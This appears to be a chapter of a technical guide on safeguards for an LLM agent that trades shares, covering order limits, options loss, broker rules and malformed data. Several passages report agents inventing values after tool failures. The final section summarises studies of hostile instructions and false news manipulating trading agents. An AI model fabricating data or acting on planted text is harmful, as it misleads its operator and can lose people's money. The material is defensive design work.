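Hale doesn't use leverage, but her runner can still adjust the order limit to how much each share typically moves. She might decide that no single order should typically gain or lose more than $6 a day. The limit is then $6 divided by the share's typical daily move, which gives $300 for a share that moves 2 per cent and $120 for one that moves 5 per cent. She keeps $300 as the maximum, even for shares that move less than 2 per cent. A sudden collapse can't be predicted from past moves, so she still needs the position limit for that case.

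### Orders that reduce risk

Suppose bad news takes the software shares from $90 to $84, and at 11:30 the agent proposes selling all 40. The order is worth $3,360, eleven times the $300 limit. If the runner applied that limit to sales, it would reject the order and leave Hale holding the falling shares. A daily loss limit that stopped all trading would also block the sale, since the account has already lost $240.

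The size, position, daily and loss limits should therefore apply only to purchases. For sales, the agent should be able to sell only shares that the account holds and that no other sell order already covers. In this case the broker's stop order covers all 40 shares, so the runner has to cancel it and wait for the broker to confirm the cancellation before sending the new sale. If both orders filled, the account would have sold 80 shares while owning 40, and would be short 40.

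This exemption would let a faulty agent sell everything in one morning. Hale might miss a later rise and owe tax on the gains, but the money would still be in her account. She can keep the price band on sales and set the runner to alert her to any sale above $300 without delaying the order.

Automatic exits can reduce risk without a new decision by the model. Barton and colleagues tested a rule that closes each DXAP position after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain. It improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.57), and about 60 per cent of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. The simulator filled orders at the exact market price, so a real stop would probably have done somewhat worse when prices fell fast. Such a rule can limit losses from bad purchases, but none of the 16 exit rules in the study made the fleet profitable.

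An exit order also has to reach the exchange. During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 newly opened DXAP positions had no protective order because the system had reached a quota on such orders and didn't retry after the error. A limit shouldn't block protective orders while still allowing new positions, as this quota did.

Barton and colleagues recommend a single request that opens the position and sets up its protection together, so neither can happen alone. Some brokers accept such combined orders. With others, Hale's runner has to place a stop order as soon as a purchase fills, for the number of shares bought. If the broker refuses the stop, the runner should retry, then block further purchases and alert her. Protective orders shouldn't count towards the four orders a day.

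### How a $400 risk becomes $9,900

When an account simply owns shares, selling some of them reduces the amount at risk. With options, a sale can increase it enormously.

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a certain date. The seller has to buy those shares if the buyer uses that right. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95. Together the two puts, called a spread, bring in $1 a share, or $100. If the shares become worthless, the agent has to buy them at $100 but can sell them at $95. It loses $5 a share, less the $1 it received, or $400 in total.

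If the agent drops the $95 put, nothing limits the fall. It still has to buy at $100, and the shares may be worth nothing:

| Share price when the options expire | With both puts | Without the $95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | Gain of $100 | Gain of $100 |
| $95 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $400 |
| $50 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $4,900 |
| $0 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $9,900 |

The possible loss is now $9,900, about 25 times larger and nearly equal to Hale's whole account. This assumes the agent still keeps only $1 a share. If it had never bought the $95 put, saving its cost would have made the largest loss slightly smaller.

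An order size limit wouldn't catch this change. In both versions, the agent sells one $100 put and takes in money, so a limit on contracts or on dollars spent would allow either. The agent also still expects the shares to stay above $100. Wang and Saxena point out that an attacker could encourage the change without lying. An article could correctly report that the protective put usually expires worthless, and an agent might conclude that it is a waste of money.

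An agent that sells a call option without owning the shares has no limit on its possible loss. The call gives its buyer the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, and a share price has no upper limit. If the strike is $100 and the share price reaches $300, the agent loses $20,000, less what it received for the call.

A useful limit for options therefore applies to the largest possible loss. Code can calculate this exactly for options on one stock with the same expiry date, because the profit or loss at expiry changes in a straight line between strikes. The code calculates the profit or loss at a share price of zero and at each strike, then takes the worst result. It must also check whether the account has sold more calls than its shares and purchased calls cover. If so, the potential loss is unlimited as the share price rises, and the code should refuse the order.

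The same calculation identifies orders that reduce risk. Selling the $95 put raises the largest possible loss by about $9,500, so it shouldn't get the exemption that share sales get, even though it looks like closing a position. Wang and Saxena also recommend checking each half of a spread separately, in case only the sale fills. Some brokers accept both halves as one order, which reduces that danger.

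### How many options agents have such limits

Wang and Saxena looked for these protections in systems that people can already use. Six searches on GitHub, a site where developers share code, returned 765 projects. A keyword filter left 468, which the researchers read to find 215 in which a language model helped make options-trading decisions. Most of the 215 were very new, with 129 created in the two weeks around a single programming contest, and 161 had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

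The researchers then scored 26 systems in detail. These were all eight broker interfaces for agents that they found, both research systems, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine less popular projects chosen for variety. For each of 18 safeguards, they recorded whether it was enforced outside the model, was optional or depended on the model, or was not mentioned in the documentation. They also recorded whether a person had to approve orders and how much the worst permitted order could lose under the most permissive settings.

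| Group | Systems | Can send orders | No mandatory human step | Unlimited loss possible | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, 20 or more stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, chosen for variety | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Of the 17 systems that can trade without a mandatory human step, ten have no approval gate. The other seven have a gate that is off by default, that a setting can remove, or that the agent can clear itself. At the broker tastytrade, for example, an agent must first request a trial run of its order, which returns a code that the same agent can then use to send the order. The trial run can catch a careless mistake, but it does not stop an agent that persists with a wrong order.

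Unlimited loss is possible even when a customer must approve every order. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation both require this approval, but a customer can still approve an uncovered call. Wang and Saxena count both brokers' systems among the 13 that can reach unlimited loss, which is reasonable for a worst-case measure but doesn't mean the loss is likely.

The count of ten systems with a limit outside the model is probably too generous, because it includes systems that require a person to confirm each order, even if they have no dollar limit. Only four of the 22 calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a limit on it before opening a position. Even a perfect loss limit wouldn't make the agent's information reliable, and none of the 26 systems checks whether its news sources are genuine.

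These counts describe documentation, not the behaviour of running systems. One person did the original scoring without a second person checking it, and a language model helped score the 13 systems added later. Because the nine projects were hand-picked, the totals are also a poor estimate of how common each problem is. Of the other 17 systems, 11 can reach unlimited loss. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss from an autonomous options agent, so the survey shows only what could happen.

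The broker's policy often matters more than the agent's code. Alpaca doesn't allow uncovered options at any permission level, so an agent can't sell them there. Two of the open-source projects, *schwab-mcp* and *tasty-agent*, have no such check and can do whatever the customer's account allows. Since Hale's agent trades only shares, she should leave options switched off in the account itself.

### The US market access rule

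Brokers have to check orders too, under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with access to an exchange must have controls designed to block three kinds of order before they get there:

- orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the broker past a limit on its own capital
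- orders outside appropriate limits on price or size
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker must keep its financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't leave them to a customer's software. It must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that the rule covers orders from computers as well as people. It therefore applies to an agent's share orders, but it doesn't cover futures. The rule sets no dollar amounts, so each broker chooses its own thresholds and has to be able to justify them.

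The rule applies to brokers and dealers with market access, not to Hale or the company that made her model. It also doesn't apply to a broker that sends all its orders through another broker. The second broker has to run the checks instead, and it sets a credit limit for the first broker as a whole. That limit could cover thousands of customers, so there may be no separate limit on Hale's account.

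The rule's financial checks exist mainly to protect the broker and the wider market. If Hale's agent buys $300 of the wrong share with cash in the account, the broker takes almost no risk and has little reason to refuse the order. The duplicate check might catch a runner that sends the same order 50 times in a minute, but it probably wouldn't catch purchases 90 minutes apart. Regulators are still concerned with the rule, and FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a section on it.

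Wang and Saxena want brokers to go further for agents. FINRA's rules require brokers to approve a customer for options based on the customer's experience and finances, but a broker learns nothing from these about the software that will place the orders. A separate approval for agents that excluded uncovered options would remove the risk of unlimited loss from six of the eight broker interfaces, though large losses would still be possible. For example, an agent with $10,000 in cash could sell one put with a $100 strike, fully covered by that cash, and lose nearly all the cash if the shares collapsed.

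## Malformed data and unclear broker replies

Hard limits depend on the runner having the correct order, share price and account holdings. Ordinary faults can make any of these unreliable. The model's answer may break off halfway, a price feed may send a field with no number in it, or the broker may report success without giving an order number. Ruth Hale's runner should then fail closed, which means adding no new risk until it can read the input again. This works for faults visible in the data's format, but a correctly formatted false news story needs other defences.

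### Matching the response to the fault

The runner can drop a single item such as a news story, skip one order, end the cycle without sending anything, or block purchases and call Hale. The more decisions depend on the damaged input, the stronger the response has to be:

| Fault | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Output the code can't parse | The model's answer breaks off halfway through an order | Ask the model once more, then end the cycle |
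| Missing field | A news story has no date | Drop the story |
| Missing field | A proposed order has no price | Skip the order |
| Missing field | The account data has no cash figure | End the cycle |
| Impossible number | A quote of −$50 | Skip orders for that share |
| Wrong unit | A position limit of 12 where the code expects 0.12 | Block purchases and call Hale |
| Stale timestamp | At 10:00, the latest quote dates from 9:31 | Fetch it again, then skip the order |
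| Success without proof of an order | The broker's reply has no order number | Look for the order at the broker, and call Hale if its status stays unclear |

A wrong unit needs a person because it affects every cycle, and code can't determine which number Hale meant. The timestamp check should also reject times in the future. In early March, a quote stamped 15:00 UTC is current at 10:00 in New York, but code that ignores the time zone would treat it as five hours in the future.

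The runner can safely request prices or a model answer again, because no order has gone out yet. The program in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) sends the model a list of the errors in its answer and allows up to three more attempts. One retry is probably enough for Hale, since prices move while the model tries again. The second answer may contain a different decision, so the runner should record both answers.

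Ending a cycle must not affect protective orders that the broker already holds. An emergency routine that cancels every open order after an error would remove the stop order on the 40 software shares in Hale's account. If the price then fell from $90 to $70 before she looked, she would lose $800, compared with about $360 if the stop had sold the shares near $81.

In STEWARD, the paper-trading system built by Feng and colleagues, a failure can prevent an action but never cause one. If the agent that checks a plan's risk fails, the system rejects the plan. If the agent that reviews existing holdings fails, the system does not decide to sell, and the stop orders stay with the broker. A missed sale leaves the existing risk in place, so the second case is safe only because of those stops.

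AllPath had a fault of this kind when a program it used for trading options disappeared from its computer. It had already sold the shares in a trade, but for two and a half hours it could not close the option position in the same trade, and it logged 18 errors. Zhang concludes that the system should check such programs before it needs them, and that its alert for a missing program should look different from an ordinary order error.

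### Dropping one item from a list

STEWARD's code checks each item in a list separately. If one entry in a report on 80 companies is malformed, the code drops it and keeps the other 79. In 1,632 model calls, 13 items failed these checks, and none of the failures ended a session.

Dropping malformed items suits lists whose items don't depend on each other, such as news stories, but orders often do. Suppose Hale's agent proposes selling ten software shares and buying six retailer shares, to move money from one company to the other. If the code drops a malformed sale and keeps the purchase, the account ends up with more shares at risk, which the agent never proposed. Hale's runner should therefore reject the whole set of orders if one is malformed. Dropping an item can also make a report look more favourable, for example if the malformed entry was the only warning about a company, so the record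 should show what the runner dropped.

### Impossible numbers and wrong units

AllPath's price feed once returned a previous closing price that wasn't a finite number. Programming languages have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero. In most languages, every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false, so NaN can disable a safety check without causing an error.

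Hale's runner blocks purchases after a $200 loss since the last close. If the last close is NaN, the loss is NaN too, and these two versions of the check behave differently:

```
unsafe:  if loss > 200: block purchases
         otherwise: allow purchases

safe:    if loss is a finite number and loss <= 200: allow purchases
         otherwise: block purchases
```

In the unsafe version, "NaN > 200" is false, so the agent may keep buying. A stop rule in the runner's own code would fail similarly, because "price < 81" is never true when the price is NaN. AllPath's code checks numbers on arrival, so it caught the bad price. Zhang advises letting such a value cause an obvious failure in one place before it can reach a comparison.

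Replacing a missing number with zero can be worse than leaving it blank. If the number of shares the agent holds in a retailer is missing and the code reads it as zero, the agent may buy the position again.

AllPath's position limits were written in per cent, but the system used decimals. A range check would have caught the fault, because a weight stored as a decimal should lie between 0 and 1 in an account that can't borrow. A check for finite numbers would have missed it. The code shouldn't convert the number automatically, however. A rule that divides values above 1 by 100 works for 12 but leaves 0.5 unchanged, even if the writer meant 0.5 per cent. Putting the unit in the field's name, such as "max_weight_decimal", makes the mistake less likely.

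The operator approved a single revision that fixed AllPath's limits and removed a rule for buying shares after a price rise. Approving a repair separately is better, because a person relieved to see a bug fixed may pay less attention to the other change.

### Why code has to find the fault before the model reads it

A language model may notice damaged data, but it may also invent what is missing. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks with files, databases and web requests, and caused faults in 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of its data, the agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3 per cent of runs. When access to a file was denied, they did this in only 15.3 per cent of runs and usually admitted that they had no result. In one run, an agent received only half the rows and so reported total revenue of $32,000 instead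 of $48,750.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a similar contrast when the requested value was unusable. If the reply was marked as an error, no answers were dishonest, meaning that the model never invented a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. If the reply was marked "ok", the results depended on the fault:

| Fault in a reply marked "ok" | Dishonest answers |
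|---|---|
| Value hidden by a "redacted" label | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date data | 18.6% |
| Missing field | 14.0% |
| Empty reply | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The low figure for cut-off replies is consistent with the 38.3 per cent because the requested value was visibly missing in this test, whereas the half-table of revenue looked complete.

The main figures come from testing Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on questions about invented company records. A newer model may do better at reading a brokerage account, but Hale doesn't need to rely on that. Her runner can replace a bad value with "price unavailable" and let the model decline to answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), models often gave a number even after a warning that the data was wrong. Permission to answer "cannot be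 determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1 to 18.2 per cent. Sethi and colleagues had the model declare whether it had retrieved the data before answering, and the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent.

Some incomplete replies look normal, so the runner has to check them against other data. If the broker's list of positions omits Hale's software shares, her cash and listed positions add up to $6,400, but a separate request for the account's total value returns $10,000. The $3,600 difference is a reason to end the cycle before passing the list to the model.

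A second model detects such faults less reliably. Kaynar and colleagues first used a model to detect invented answers. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. They then used code to do most of the checking of final answers, comparing them with the tools' output. With this code and a model supervising each step, the share of runs ending in invented answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent.

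### Success replies that don't prove an order

During the weeks when AllPath's agent could change its rules without approval, the system sent option orders while the market was closed. The broker replied with HTTP 200, the web's code for a successful request, but gave no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. They came from five one-time rules, which fire once and then stay off until the operator resets them, so all five were used up without any trades taking place.

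If one of those rules had been a stop-loss, the position would have lost its protection while the record showed a sale in progress. The operator found this fault by reading the journal. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error. A one-time rule should also stay active, but locked against firing again, until the broker confirms the order.

Barton and colleagues found a more general version of this problem in DXAP, their fleet of crypto-trading agents. In one test, 14.9 per cent of tool calls failed even though the transport layer, which delivers the messages, reported success. A runner that checked only delivery would have recorded these failures as successes. The figure covers all kinds of tool calls, not just orders.

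The Model Context Protocol, which Robinhood and other brokers use to connect agents, makes it easy to mistake a failed request for a successful one. According to the protocol's *Errors*, a tool that fails returns a successful message with an error flag inside it. A program that checks only whether a message arrived will miss the flag.

Interactive Brokers' *Place Order* lists three replies that can all arrive as successes:

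| Reply | What has happened |
|---|---|
| An order number and a status | The broker has the order |
| A message number and a warning | Nothing has gone to the market, and the broker is waiting for confirmation |
| An error message | The broker has refused the order |

In the broker's example, the customer gets a warning that the price is more than 3 per cent away from the market and has to confirm the order. Customers can switch off such warnings in advance, but an unattended agent should keep them on. If one appears, Hale's runner should leave the order unconfirmed and call her. It shouldn't send other orders in the meantime, because that invalidates the one awaiting confirmation.

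Published reliability figures can leave out malformed actions. DX Terminal Pro, an earlier system by the same researchers, settled 99.9 per cent of submitted transactions, but Barton and colleagues excluded malformed outputs from that figure because the software had rejected them before submission. The figure therefore does not measure how often the model produced valid orders.

### Orders with an unknown outcome

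If the connection drops just after the runner sends an order for six shares of a retailer, the runner should record the order's status as "unknown", because either "failed" or "submitted" would be a guess.

According to the crypto exchange Binance's *General Info*, the code 503 means that an order may have succeeded if the message is "Unknown error", but that it failed if the message is "Service Unavailable". A runner that reads only the code can't tell the two cases apart.

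Hale's earlier program resends an unanswered order once with the same idempotency key, which isn't safe with every broker. tastytrade's *Idempotency & retries* explains that the broker's identifier helps customers find an order but doesn't block a second order that reuses it. According to a reply in the Binance developer forum thread *How is exclude duplicate order execution by API?*, Binance accepts a repeated identifier once the first order has filled. A market order can fill within seconds, so the identifier offers little protection against duplicating the orders most likely to have gone through.

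Hale can replace the resend with a query:

```
send the order once, with its key
if the reply contains an order number: record "accepted"
else if it is a refusal that the broker documents: record "refused"
else: record "unknown"
```

while the order is "unknown":
    count it as filled when checking purchase limits
    send no other order for the same share
    ask the broker for today's orders with this key,
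        including filled, cancelled and refused ones
    if the order is there: copy the broker's status
    if it is missing after three queries over two minutes:
        call the operator and end the cycle
```

The status has to be saved across restarts so that the next cycle can resolve it before requesting anything new from the model. The query also has to include closed orders, because an order that filled immediately may no longer be listed as open. Alpaca's *Placing Orders* describes a search by the customer's own identifier and a live stream of order updates, and recommends the stream for tracking an order's state.

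If the order is missing, tastytrade considers it safe to send it again with the same identifier. Hale can be more cautious because missing one purchase would do her little harm. The runner can wait, then reconcile its own record with the broker's orders, fills and positions. If the position has grown by six shares but the search finds no order, the identifier may be wrong or the search incomplete, and a person should investigate. If all three broker records show no trade, the agent can propose the purchase again in the next cycle. The $300 should still count towards the day's limit in case the first order appears late.

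The trial-run code that tastytrade requires from agents works only once, so resending the same message fails. But an agent that starts over can still get a new code and buy twice.

A sale is more urgent when its outcome is unknown. Suppose the software shares fall to $84 and the agent decides to sell all 40. The runner cancels the stop order at $81, then sends the sell order, and the connection drops. Hale has either sold the shares or still holds all 40 with no protection. If the broker confirms that it has no such sell order, the runner should immediately restore the stop. If the broker doesn't respond, the runner should call Hale, who can telephone the broker. If a broker can replace the stop with the sell order in a single request, the shares may never be unprotected.

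### How a lenient parser creates a wrong order

A parser is code that turns text into data a program can use. A lenient parser tries to repair text that breaks the expected format, and the result can be a valid order that nobody proposed. All four of these invented examples would pass Hale's limits:

| Repair | What the model wrote | What the runner sends |
|---|---|---|
| Close the brackets of a cut-off answer | A sale of 40 shares that breaks off after the "4" | A sale of 4 shares |
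| Search the text for an order | "I would not buy 6 shares before the results" | A purchase of 6 shares |
| Reduce a number to the permitted maximum | A purchase of "600", perhaps meaning dollars | A purchase of 6 shares |
| Accept a field with a similar name | "shares_held: 6", with no number of shares to buy | A purchase of 6 shares |

In the first case, 36 shares that the agent tried to sell remain in the account. The record would show a successful sale, so the mistake could be hard to find.

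Such repairs may be reasonable when an error affects only a test score. *GutenOCR* (2026), which tests models that read text in images, accepts any field whose name contains "text" or "label" and moves coordinates outside the image back to its edge. This helps to compare models that format their answers differently. Matching names loosely in a broker's reply could be costly. Interactive Brokers puts the order number in "order_id" and a warning's number in "id", so a parser that accepted any field whose name contains "id" would record an unconfirmed warning as a completed order.

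*Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) describes a program that can recover the longest readable part of a cut-off answer, then discards any invalid items without rewriting them. The task is mathematical, so a poor suggestion probably wastes only some computing time. The same checks wouldn't protect Hale, because a sale of four shares is a valid order.

A default answer has a similar effect. In the code for *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the program can choose "GREEN" for an agent playing a game after ten unreadable answers. The researchers never saw such a failure with their main model, so it didn't affect those results. In a trading program, even "do nothing" is a poor default if it is recorded as the model's decision, because Hale might believe that the agent had considered selling and decided against it.

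The service an agent queries can also be too lenient with malformed input. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) searched a business database for companies with 51 to 200 employees. The search returned 28,417 results when the range was written as "51,200" and 160,884 when it was written as "51-200", the same number as a search with no range. The service had ignored the part it couldn't read and reported success. If a stock-screening service did this, an agent that asked for large companies could receive tiny ones too.

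### Evidence for accepting a new format

Sometimes the unfamiliar format is correct and the runner is out of date. Suppose that on Tuesday 16 March, Hale's broker starts to send the order number as "orderId" when her code expects "order_id". The runner marks the first order as unknown, finds it by its key, blocks purchases and calls her. She should collect five pieces of evidence before changing the parser:

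| Evidence | In Hale's case | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The saved original | The complete reply, unaltered, with the request and the time | Repairing a version that the log has already shortened or cleaned |
| A reproduced cause | The same reply to an order in the broker's test system | Treating one corrupted message as a new format |
| Confirmation | A notice from the broker, or an order in the account with that number | Mistaking another number for the order number |
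| A test built from the real sample | The new parser reads the saved reply, and still rejects warnings and error messages | Making the repair too broad |
| A dry run | A full cycle that uses the saved reply and sends nothing | Breaking another part of the runner |

Until then, the reply stays in quarantine, unaltered and unused. The dry run needs the saved reply because it sends no order for the broker to answer.

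Documentation alone isn't enough to establish the format of a broker's replies. The text of one Interactive Brokers page calls the order ID field "orderId", but the example reply on the same page uses "order_id". A programmer who relied on the text could write a parser that rejects the reply to every successful order. Only a real reply would show which name the broker uses.

The fault may also be in Hale's own code. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of tools for biological research, confirmed 91 cases in which a tool appeared to work but lost information or functions. Of these, 52 came from the provider's service and 25 from the wrapper, the code that connects the agent to that service. If Hale's wrapper renames the field, she should fix the wrapper, because a more lenient parser would hide the cause.

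A repair should cover only the format Hale has seen. The parser in *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) recovers an answer from malformed text only if the text contains one complete final action. The study reports 24 such recoveries in 5,000 decisions in one set of tests. Hale's runner should also count its repairs and warn her if the number rises. It shouldn't send the old order once the repair works, because the price will have moved.

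### Repairs written in advance

An operator could try to avoid all this by writing repairs in advance for every fault that seems likely. The best reason to do this is that a fault can first occur at a bad time. If the broker changes its format while Hale is on a flight, her agent may miss every purchase until she lands. Some faults in the model's answers are also predictable, such as an extra sentence before the data.

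But a guessed repair hasn't been tested on the fault it is meant to fix. The real fault may look similar but mean something else, as with the two kinds of "id", and the repair may then let the agent place a wrong order when it would otherwise have stopped harmlessly. Repairs also accumulate. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running agents over long periods, warns that they become a collection of special cases that silently accept gradual changes in a model's output. Its software instead checks each answer against a fixed format and asks the model again if the answer doesn't fit.

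Internet engineers have had a similar debate about the old advice that a program should be strict in what it sends and tolerant in what it accepts. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) write in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that tolerating unexpected inputs is no longer considered best practice in all scenarios. They are writing about network protocols, where tolerated errors accumulate over time and make systems harder to connect.

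Hale would probably lose little by waiting. If her model's answers were malformed as often as in those 5,000 decisions, about 0.5 per cent of the time, she would lose roughly five of the year's 1,000 cycles, and asking the model again would save some of them. That rate comes from a different model playing a game, so her own record will be a better guide after a few months. Waiting is a bigger problem for an agent that must sell at a particular moment, but a stop order at the broker handles that better than guessing what a malformed answer meant.

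Hale can still prepare for faults that the provider documents, such as Binance's two meanings of 503, because she doesn't have to guess what they mean. NexusTrader, an open-source trading library, does this by distinguishing four outcomes: the order was refused, it never left the computer, the exchange confirmed it after a delay, or its status is still unknown. Hale can use guessed faults as tests during paper trading by cutting a reply short, replacing a price with NaN or removing an order number. The runner passes if it sends no new order, leaves the stop orders in place and saves the damaged input.

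## Unusual inputs that pass every format check

Suppose that at 11:30 on a Tuesday, Ruth Hale's price feed shows her software shares at $45, down from Monday's close of $90. The price is a positive number in dollars with a current timestamp, so it passes every check for malformed data. Those checks can't show whether anyone traded at $45, or what such a trade would mean for her account.

The same price could have several causes:

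| Cause | Shares Hale owns | Loss | What she would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed is wrong | 40 | None | No trade |
| The company split each share into two | 80 | None | No trade, and new figures throughout the runner |
| The company gave holders one $45 share in a new company for each share they owned | 40 old and 40 new | None | A decision about the new shares |
| The shares lost half their value | 40, or none if the stop order has filled | Up to $1,800 | A check that the stop order worked |

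An agent that sees only the price may sell in all four cases. To tell them apart, the runner needs a second price source, company notices and the broker's current share count.

### Is an extreme price an error?

These numbers are illustrative. A feed falsely shows a 50 per cent fall once in 10,000 readings, and a real fall of that size happens once in 1,000,000. In a million readings, Hale should expect about 100 false falls and one real one. The runner has already ruled out a split, so a single reading of $45 is about 100 times more likely to be an error than a real fall.

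Now a second, independent feed also shows $45. If the first feed is wrong, the second repeats the same error by coincidence only once in 10,000 times, so both are wrong once in 100,000,000 readings. A real fall would appear on both feeds, so its chance is still one in 1,000,000. The odds have reversed:

| Evidence | Chance of a shared or single error | Chance of a real fall | Likelier explanation |
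|---|---|---|---|
| One feed shows the fall | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Error, by 100 to 1 |
| An independent feed agrees | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Real fall, by 100 to 1 |
| A feed that copies the first agrees | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Error, by 100 to 1 |

A second feed that copies the first adds nothing, and even occasional copying matters a lot. If it copies the first 1 per cent of the time, both will be wrong about once in 1,000,000 readings, and the odds are roughly even. Hale should therefore find out where each feed gets its prices, because her broker and a separate data company may buy them from the same supplier.

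The odds also depend on the day, because large falls are more common when a company reports its results. If a real 50 per cent fall happened once in 10,000 readings on such days, a single feed would already give even odds that the fall was real.

If the second feed still shows $90, one of the two feeds is wrong or late. The runner can block purchases of the share and request both prices again. It shouldn't average them, because the share may not have traded at $67.50.

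A bad price can also undermine a hard limit. Hale's price band rejects orders more than 2 per cent from the latest quote, but if that quote is wrong, the band will be wrong too. If the feed showed $180 for a $90 share, an order to buy at $181 would pass. For a heavily traded share, the order would probably still fill near $90, but for a thinly traded one Hale could pay much more.

Automatic emergency sales need verified prices too. STEWARD, the system built by Feng and colleagues, sells everything after a 3 per cent daily loss. In Hale's account, a false price drop from $90 to $45 would look like an 18 per cent loss. If she copied STEWARD's rule without a second price source, one wrong price could make the runner sell every share she owns.

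Few published systems seem to have such a check. Wang and Saxena surveyed 26 options-trading systems and found none that cross-checked market data against an independent feed or authenticated its text sources, although eight instructed the model to take care with those sources. None fully enforced rules for sudden price gaps, trading halts and out-of-date data. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 20 had no documented input protection outside the model, which is hard to explain by poor documentation alone.

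### Splits and trading halts

After a two-for-one split, two independent feeds will both correctly show $45, but that doesn't mean Hale has lost money. The runner should look for a split notice from the broker before comparing the new price with Monday's, then confirm that the number of shares has doubled. If the price updates before the share count, the account will appear to have lost $1,800, so the runner should block purchases until both reflect the split.

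Hale should also find out whether her broker adjusted her stop order, cancelled it or left it unchanged. She set it at $81 for 40 shares, which is equivalent to $40.50 for 80 shares after the split. If the order is unchanged, it could sell 40 of her 80 shares at about $45 for no good reason. If the broker cancelled it, all 80 would be unprotected.

A trading halt can be harder to notice because the price looks normal. Suppose the exchange halts the software shares at 11:00 while the company prepares an announcement. The feed may keep sending the last price, $90, even with new timestamps, so at 11:30 the agent's data looks like a calm market although trading has stopped. If trading resumes at $60, the stop order will sell the 40 shares at about $60 each, not $81, for about $1,200 less than they were worth before the halt.

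The runner should therefore request each share's trading status separately from its price. During a halt, it should report to the model that the share isn't trading, send no new orders for it, and leave the stop in place. When trading resumes, the agent needs a new price before it proposes anything, because the old one is no longer a useful guide.

### A real fall that agents misunderstood

Even a correct price can lead an agent to make a bad trade if the agent doesn't account for the market's rules. DX Terminal Pro, the cryptocurrency market described earlier, periodically eliminated the token with the lowest total market value. The system used the money in that token's trading pool to buy the leading token, and compensated the eliminated token's holders in proportion to their holdings. An agent could therefore do better by holding a token about to be eliminated than by selling it as its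 price collapsed.

In a test before launch, a token called DOGPANTS crashed during its elimination. The prompt mentioned the crash before the compensation. According to Barton and colleagues, the agents treated the crash as proof that their reason for owning the token had failed, and they placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours.

The developers corrected this by giving the agents the payout rules, copied almost directly from the market's published documentation and placed before the price fall. They didn't give the agents a fixed order to hold, because holding would have been wrong whenever the market price was higher than the expected payout. With the rules, the agents could compare the two.

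Afterwards, the share of available money that the affected test group invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 per cent, the largest single change in the pre-launch tests. This measures how much the agents invested, so it is only indirect evidence that they would handle the next elimination well. The test also used only one model, in a market with unusual rules, but the fix is easy to copy.

A spin-off, in which a company creates a new company and gives the new shares to its existing shareholders, could cause a similar misunderstanding. If Hale's software company did this, each of her $90 shares would become a $45 share in the old company and a $45 share in the new one. The chart of the old share would show a 50 per cent fall, although Hale would still own $3,600 of shares. The runner can put the spin-off's terms before the price in the text it sends to the model. Hale also has to change the stop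 order before the spin-off, because the broker could otherwise sell the old shares when they drop below $81.

This works only if someone has recognised the event. The runner can keep a list of event types it can explain, such as ordinary dividends and splits. If the broker sends a notice of any other type, the runner should block purchases of that share and pass the notice to Hale.

### Text written to influence an agent

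Most price errors are accidents, but anyone can publish a false story to make agents trade. Hostile text can influence which share an agent chooses, whether it buys or sells, how much it trades and when. If the agent has a memory or can revise its own rules, the text can affect later cycles too. In options trading, hostile text can change the strike, the expiry date or the protective half of a spread without changing the agent's forecast of the price's direction.

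A size limit doesn't detect any of this, since a manipulated order can be small. A human approver may miss it too, because the order looks ordinary and the approver usually doesn't see the text that prompted it.

Hostile text can contain instructions or false information, and the two need different defences. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, compared them in about 10,000 decisions on 15 US shares. Instructions hidden in the agent's inputs changed 14 per cent of its decisions on average, while false news changed 62 per cent. An agent can often ignore text that tells it to abandon its task, but a false report that a chief executive has been arrested looks like the evidence it is supposed to use.

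The study counted any change in the agent's action or quantity, even if it would not have lost money. The main agent was also simple, making one call to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. GPT-4o, a stronger model, completely resisted some other kinds of manipulation, but invented facts still changed its decisions 93 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Models from late 2026 may do better, but Hale would have to test that.

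Each false item in the study led the agent to commit about $16,000, or 80 per cent of its buying power. Hale's order limit would cap a purchase based on false good news at $300. False bad news is a bigger problem for her because the limit doesn't apply to sales. An invented scandal could make her agent sell all 40 software shares, and no size check would stop it.

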